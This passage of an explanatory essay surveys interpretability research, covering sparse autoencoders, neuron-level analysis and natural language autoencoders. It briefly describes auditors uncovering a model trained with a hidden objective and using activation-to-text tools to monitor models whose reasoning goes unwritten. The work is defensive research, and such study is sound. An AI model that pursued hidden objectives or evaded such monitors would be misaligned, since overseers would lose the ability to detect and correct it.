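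Researchers are still working on SAEs. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models, includes a set of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained for its Gemma 3 models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is one of several recent papers on training them. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) still called SAEs a valuable tool and introduced a version that averages activations over a whole turn of a conversation.

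Some researchers now question whether networks need an SAE. The main justification for using one was that a network's neurons are too tangled to read. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons in one part of a language model can describe its computations with as few units as SAE latents can. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay presented as a working hypothesis, Cammarata goes further and argues that people can understand most neurons in modern networks.

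Neurons are already part of the network, so using them doesn't require training a second network that introduces error. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (November 2026) tested neurons on safety tasks. Selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received extra training. However, the names given to neurons are still guesses based on examples, and later layers can change a neuron's effects.

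Another alternative describes activations in ordinary sentences instead of a list of latents. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation and another to rebuild the activation from the description. They object that SAEs can express an activation only with a fixed list of latents, which can have unpredictable gaps.

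This method helped researchers trace a fault in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had wrongly concluded that the user's first language was Russian. The researchers searched the training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. These records confirmed the explanation, as records had for the blood-clotting test at Münster.

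Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also returned to the model with the hidden objective. An automated auditor that could read the descriptions found the cause of the model's behaviour more effectively than the alternatives they tested, and could succeed without access to the training data. This is a useful advance because the original audit could not separate the value of its interpretability tools from that of the data.

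The descriptions resemble a GAM plot even less than latents do. They account for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations, and they can contain invented details. For a text about a royal dynasty, for instance, a description might mention a king who is not in the text. The researchers therefore look for themes that recur across neighbouring words and check them with other methods.

Anthropic's interpretability team also changed its priorities over the year to December 2026. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them down into interpretable components, which is what SAEs were designed to do. Full understanding has proved difficult, and the team now focuses on work that can improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing down their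 reasoning, so people who read only the text can miss what a model is doing.

Anthropic already uses tools that translate activations into text to help monitor its models in everyday use. The team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.
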